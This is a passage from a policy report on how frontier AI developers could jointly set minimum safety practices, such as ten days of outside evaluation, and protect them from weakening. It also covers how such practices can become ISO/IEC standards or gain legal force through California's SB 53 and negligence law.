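| Majority to raise, unanimity to lower | 3 | 4 | The fourth firm keeps the floor at ten days |
| Each firm decides alone | None | None | There is no shared floor |

Requiring unanimous agreement makes a practice harder to weaken, but it also lets one firm block an improvement. The practice may then lose its value even if its wording stays the same, for example if models become too advanced for the test it requires.

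If each firm decides alone and may match its most lenient rival, one firm that gives evaluators no time lets the other three do the same. A promise like OpenAI's to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline, but a firm could keep it by giving evaluators a single day.

Requiring more votes to weaken a practice than to strengthen it avoids the main faults of the other rules. But members may hesitate to raise a minimum standard if they know that one firm can stop them from lowering it again. The group could therefore let a simple majority reverse each increase during its first year.

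Members will also disagree about what counts as weakening. For example, a firm might propose replacing a ten-day test with a harder five-day test. The group could count any change as weakening if it would permit a release that the old text would have blocked. It could also let someone outside the member firms settle disputes.

### Rules that protect the floor

Five rules would prevent most of the problems above:

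| Rule | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Version numbers | Every change, however small, creates a new numbered version, and old versions stay online |
| Public change log | The log shows the old and new wording side by side and how each member voted |
| Stated reasons | The proposer explains the change and the evidence for it at least 30 days before the vote |
| Higher bar for weakening | Two-thirds of members can strengthen the practice, but only all of them together can weaken it |
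| Expiry date | Each version expires after two years unless members renew or replace it |

A single developer can adopt the first three rules for its own framework. A complete change log would have addressed Adler's complaint. With 30 days' notice, critics of Anthropic's security change could have responded before the company released Claude Opus 4.

The expiry date can undermine the higher bar for weakening a practice. If renewal requires unanimity, one firm can end the practice by voting no. Even if renewal requires only a simple majority, firms that want to escape the practice just have to let it lapse. It is safer for a stricter version to take effect on the expiry date, as with the certificate limits. In the four-firm example, the time for evaluators could rise from 10 days to 15 after two years unless the members agreed on something else.

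## How a consortium practice becomes a formal standard or a legal duty

A consortium can hand a practice to ISO and IEC once it expects the practice to change little. Under rules that took effect in October 2026, an outside group's document can in theory become a full International Standard in about five months, but national bodies must accept the text as it stands. Earlier cases took longer. SPDX, a format for software inventories, took about 14 months, and the gene synthesis industry screened orders under its own rules for 14 years before ISO published a standard.

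A practice can also gain legal force without ISO. California requires the largest frontier AI developers to explain how they take account of industry-consensus best practices, and US courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care.

### Deciding whether to hand a practice over

Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies handle settled "trailing-edge" matters and leave "leading-edge" ones to more agile partners. For example, an ISO standard could set out how to evaluate a model, and MLCommons could supply the benchmarks. Roberts and Ziosi prefer this to wider use of the quick procedures, which might weaken the consensus that gives formal bodies their reputation and still leave those bodies slower than a consortium.

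A group can divide a single practice in the same way. In the ten-day testing practice proposed earlier, ISO could standardise the duty to admit an outside evaluator and publish a summary, while the group kept the list of tests. ISO and IEC allow a standard to refer to another organisation's document if that document is widely accepted and publicly available. An undated reference also covers later versions, so the group could replace a test without a new ISO vote. National bodies might reject an undated reference because they would be approving tests they had never seen.

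Before handing anything over, a group should ask three questions:

- **Is the practice stable?** An ordinary ISO project takes about three years, and a first edition can then stand for five more, so the text may have to last eight years.
- **Have several firms tested it?** A method that works at one company may depend on that company's staff or software.
- **Can the group describe it without secrets?** Dozens of national bodies read the drafts, and anyone can buy the finished standard.

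The table applies these questions to four practices.

| Practice | Stable? | Tested by several firms? | Describable without secrets? | Best place for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes, in outline | Yes, at least 12 | Yes | Formal standard |
| Documenting models and datasets | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Formal standard |
| Letting evaluators work inside the company | No, it began on this scale in late 2026 | Two developers | Yes | Consortium |
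| Running a particular test for help with biological weapons | No, models outgrow it | Some | Only in part | Consortium |

A group that submits a practice through the ordinary stages also gives up control of the wording. National bodies may replace "ten working days" with "an appropriate period", and the group can't stop them. It should therefore keep its own version in force until it sees the final text.

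### The quick routes since October 2026

Outside groups could previously turn a finished document into an ISO/IEC standard quickly through either the fast-track procedure or JTC 1's PAS submission. Rossi explained that a single adoption process replaced both on 5 October 2026. "PAS" now refers only to a type of document.

The new process in the ISO/IEC *Directives* has four steps:

1. A participating member, the committee's secretariat or an organisation with category A liaison proposes the document, with the consent of the group that wrote it.
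2. Participating members vote for four weeks on whether to start, and two-thirds of those voting must agree.
3. All national bodies vote for 12 weeks, under the same rules as for any enquiry draft.
4. If the document passes and needs no immediate technical change, the central office publishes it within six weeks.

These steps take 22 weeks, plus administrative time. A consortium without a sponsor can apply to the committee to become a Recognized Submitter, which requires another eight-week vote and a two-thirds majority. Its first document would therefore take at least 30 weeks in total. The status lasts two years at first, but the consortium loses it if it does not submit a document within six months, or 12 with an extension.

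The committee cannot edit the text during adoption, so it keeps minor technical comments for a later revision. If a comment requires an immediate change, the adoption ends unless the consortium agreed in advance to move the document to the slower ordinary process. The consortium keeps the copyright in its original version and can maintain the standard itself, but each revision has to go through adoption again. A group that revised its practice every year would spend about five months of each year on adoption.

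Other routes lead to documents with less authority:

| Route | Voting time | Approval needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption proposed by a member or liaison | 16 weeks | Two-thirds to start, then the usual vote for a full standard | International Standard |
| Adoption through a Recognized Submitter | 24 weeks for the first document, then 16 | The same, plus two-thirds to recognise the group | International Standard |
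| Technical Specification | 16 to 20 weeks, plus drafting | Two-thirds at both votes | A specification with a first review within five years |
| PAS based on an existing document | 8 weeks | Simple majority | A specification that lasts six years at most |
| International Workshop Agreement | No committee vote | Agreement among the workshop's participants | An agreement that lasts six years at most |

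A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) suits a practice that the consortium still expects to revise. The committee's chair can start the vote, and the committee must reconsider the text within six years. A workshop agreement needs no national votes because the workshop's participants write and approve it themselves, but this also gives governments less reason to rely on it.

Liaison status determines who can use the first route in the table. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI could propose a document to SC 42 themselves if they hold category A status. The Frontier Model Forum is not a liaison, so it would need either to have a national body propose its document or to become a Recognized Submitter.

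### SPDX, from community format to ISO/IEC 5962

A software inventory lists the components inside a program, so that a company can quickly check whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. SPDX, a format for these lists, matured in the Linux Foundation's community before it went to ISO, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025). *SPDX Becomes Internationally Recognized Standard for Software Bill of Materials* (Linux Foundation, 2021) notes that large companies had backed the format for more than a decade by the time it became an international standard.

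SPDX used the old PAS submission route. In May 2020 JTC 1 approved the Joint Development Foundation (JDF), part of the Linux Foundation, as a submitter. JDF submitted SPDX 2.2 in June, according to TFIR's *SPDX 2.2 Is The Second ISO/IEC JTC 1 Submission From JDF*. National bodies voted from 8 December 2020 to 2 March 2021, according to the front page of ISO/IEC's *Information Technology — SPDX® Specification V2.2.1* (2020). The standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, came out on 24 August 2021.

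The process lasted about 14 months, and the vote took 12 weeks of that. Almost half a year passed before voting opened, and another 25 weeks passed between the end of the vote and publication. The new adoption process may be quicker, but a group planning around its 22-week minimum should allow for similar gaps.

SPDX's developers then moved ahead of the ISO edition. In 2021 they formed a working group to add information about AI models and datasets. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, only a few of them compulsory, because it preferred a list short enough for companies to fill in over a complete one. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that outsiders had almost a year to review release candidates and proposed 20 changes to the AI parts, 16 of which the group accepted.

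The result, SPDX 3.0, came out on 16 April 2024. The ISO standard still contained version 2.2.1 in January 2026, when ISO/IEC marked it for revision. The ISO edition has no AI fields, so a contract that requires "SPDX" should name the version.

SPDX is a connecting standard, so suppliers wanted a common format anyway. A costly test for dangerous capabilities would not attract users in the same way, even if ISO adopted it just as quickly.

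### Office Open XML and the limits of speed

Office Open XML is the family of file formats that Microsoft Office uses, including .docx. Ecma International, an industry standards group, approved it in December 2006 and sent it to JTC 1 by the fast-track procedure. The document was about 6,000 pages long, and national bodies had five months to vote on it.

It failed in September 2007. Of the 32 participating members that voted, 17 (53%) were in favour, short of the required two-thirds. Of all 69 votes cast, 18 (26%) were against, just over the permitted quarter.

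National bodies had sent about 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates. Ecma wrote 1,027 responses, and delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle them. Forty hours of meetings would have allowed less than two and a half minutes per response. The delegates discussed a minority of them and decided most of the others in a single written vote. National bodies then had a month to change their positions, and the format passed with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against. South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela appealed without success, and ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2008.

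Critics also accused Microsoft of filling national committees with its allies. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered business partners marketing help if they joined the committee and voted yes. Microsoft said this was a mistake by one employee. The Swedish standards institute annulled its vote, officially because one member had voted more than once.

Microsoft's supporters could reply that most offices already used its formats, and that the process gave outsiders their first real influence over those formats. Ecma accepted many corrections. But Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting, complained in 2010 that Microsoft's new version of Office still did not save files in the standard's preferred strict form.

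Under the new adoption process, the failed vote in 2007 would have ended the quick route. Supporters would have had to give up or take the format through the ordinary stages, which allow time to discuss the comments. That is an improvement, but national bodies still get only 12 weeks, however long the document is. An expert would have to read 100 pages every working day to finish 6,000 in that time. A consortium that wants proper scrutiny should submit a short document and publish the objections it has already received, with its answers.

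### NIST's zero drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to save time before the formal process starts. In March 2025 it announced a pilot to write "zero drafts", thorough early drafts that a formal body can use as the basis for a new project. NIST publishes an outline, revises the draft in response to public comments, and then submits it as a proposal.

The pilot covers the documentation of AI models and datasets, as well as testing and evaluation. For documentation, NIST published its *Extended Outline* (2025) in September 2025 and the first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), in July 2026. Comments on the draft closed on 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). For testing and evaluation, NIST had published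 only an outline by the end of July. NIST had not announced a final version of either document by early December 2026.

The first draft provides templates for describing a model or a dataset and recommends ways to organise the work. It leaves out complete AI systems, including the filters that check a model's output, because Amironesei and Dunietz considered documentation practice for them less mature. The testing draft will offer a general framework instead of specific methods. NIST has therefore chosen more settled subjects for both drafts, and neither will specify which dangerous capabilities a frontier developer should test for.

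NIST plans to send the final version of the documentation draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it and SC 42 accepts it, the usual drafting and voting will follow, with NIST as one participant among many. If the proposal vote opens at the start of 2027 and NIST's draft eliminates the full year that the earlier timetable allowed for writing, the remaining steps would take 106 weeks. The standard would then appear in early 2029, almost four years after NIST announced the project.

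Zero drafts may do more for participation than for speed, since anyone can comment by email without joining a committee. When Roberts and Ziosi asked about such schemes, some civil society groups were doubtful because they thought only full participation would give them real influence. The committee does still make the final decisions.

### Gene synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply part of a dangerous virus. In November 2009 five of them (Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and published a common screening protocol. Members agreed to compare every ordered gene with a database of dangerous sequences, check the customer's identity, keep records for at least eight years, and refuse and report suspicious orders. The consortium has said its members account for about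 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

ISO published its own standard, ISO 20688-2, in March 2024, more than 14 years later. ISO developed it as an ordinary project rather than adopting the consortium's text.

| | Consortium's protocol | ISO 20688-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | November 2009, November 2017 and September 2024 | March 2024 |
| Subject | Screening for dangerous orders | Production and quality control of synthetic genes, with biosecurity as one part |
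| Basic method | Screen the sequence and the customer | The same |
| Who follows it | Members of the consortium | Any producer that chooses to |
| Database of dangerous sequences | Shared among members | None supplied |

ISO standardized the settled practice, that a producer should check both the order and the buyer, while the consortium kept the part that changes, because its members can add a sequence to their database without rewriting the protocol. Nobody planned this division, but it is close to the one Roberts and Ziosi recommend. It also made the delay less harmful, since most of the market was already screening.

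Later research showed why a faster group should maintain the parts of a standard that change often. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. The researchers had already worked with the software's makers on a fix, and they restricted access to the most sensitive details. An ISO committee could not easily have done either, because it needs months to change a text and circulates its drafts widely.

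The US government also tried to promote screening through research funding. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened their orders. In May 2025 the president told officials, by executive order, to revise or replace it. A new administration can weaken a funding condition as quickly as an earlier one can introduce it.

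### The duty in California's SB 53

A law can also refer to industry practice directly, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

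Such a company must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how it approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Act does not require the company to follow any particular standard or practice, and it does not define an industry-consensus best practice or specify who decides whether one exists. A company could probably meet this requirement by writing that it reviews the Frontier Model Forum's reports each year and adopts the parts that suit its models.

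The duty becomes much firmer once the company puts a specific practice in its framework. If it writes "We give an outside evaluator ten working days before each release", it must do so. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue, so the publicity may matter more than the fine.

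A consortium can use this by having every member copy the group's practice word for word into its own framework. California can then enforce a promise that the group could not enforce itself. A company can still remove the practice later if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, but the withdrawal would at least be public.

### Common practice as evidence of care

Courts can treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, as they can a formal standard, even if no statute mentions it. If five of six frontier developers run a test before release and the sixth does not, an injured person can cite the practice of the other five. The sixth developer can still argue that the test would not have prevented the harm or that its own method was as good.

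The leading US case on the limits of industry custom as evidence of reasonable care is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Radio forecasts had predicted the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that an entire industry might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He wrote that courts must make the final decision about what care requires.

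Compliance with a consortium's minimum safety practice is therefore useful evidence for a developer, but not a complete defence. If a group sets its minimum at five days of outside testing because the member that allows the least time already allows five, a court can find that a careful developer would have allowed ten.

Hand later set out a test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a firm is careless if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. In the earlier four-firm example, the practice costs 30 a year, and omitting it adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident. If an accident would do 5,000 worth of harm to the public, omitting the practice adds 100 a year in expected harm, so a court using this test would expect the firm to adopt it whether or not its rivals had. The test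 is harder to apply to frontier AI, because nobody knows these probabilities.

The consortium itself may be sued if it sets the minimum too low. *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996) concerned a man who contracted HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984, before a direct test for the virus was available. The association, whose standards most blood banks followed, had declined to recommend an indirect test that might have identified the donor as high-risk. New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding that the association was partly responsible. Other US courts have sometimes refused to hold trade associations liable for their standards, so the result depends on the state and on how much control the association had. A consortium can reduce the risk by recording why it rejected a stricter practice and reopening the question when the evidence changes.
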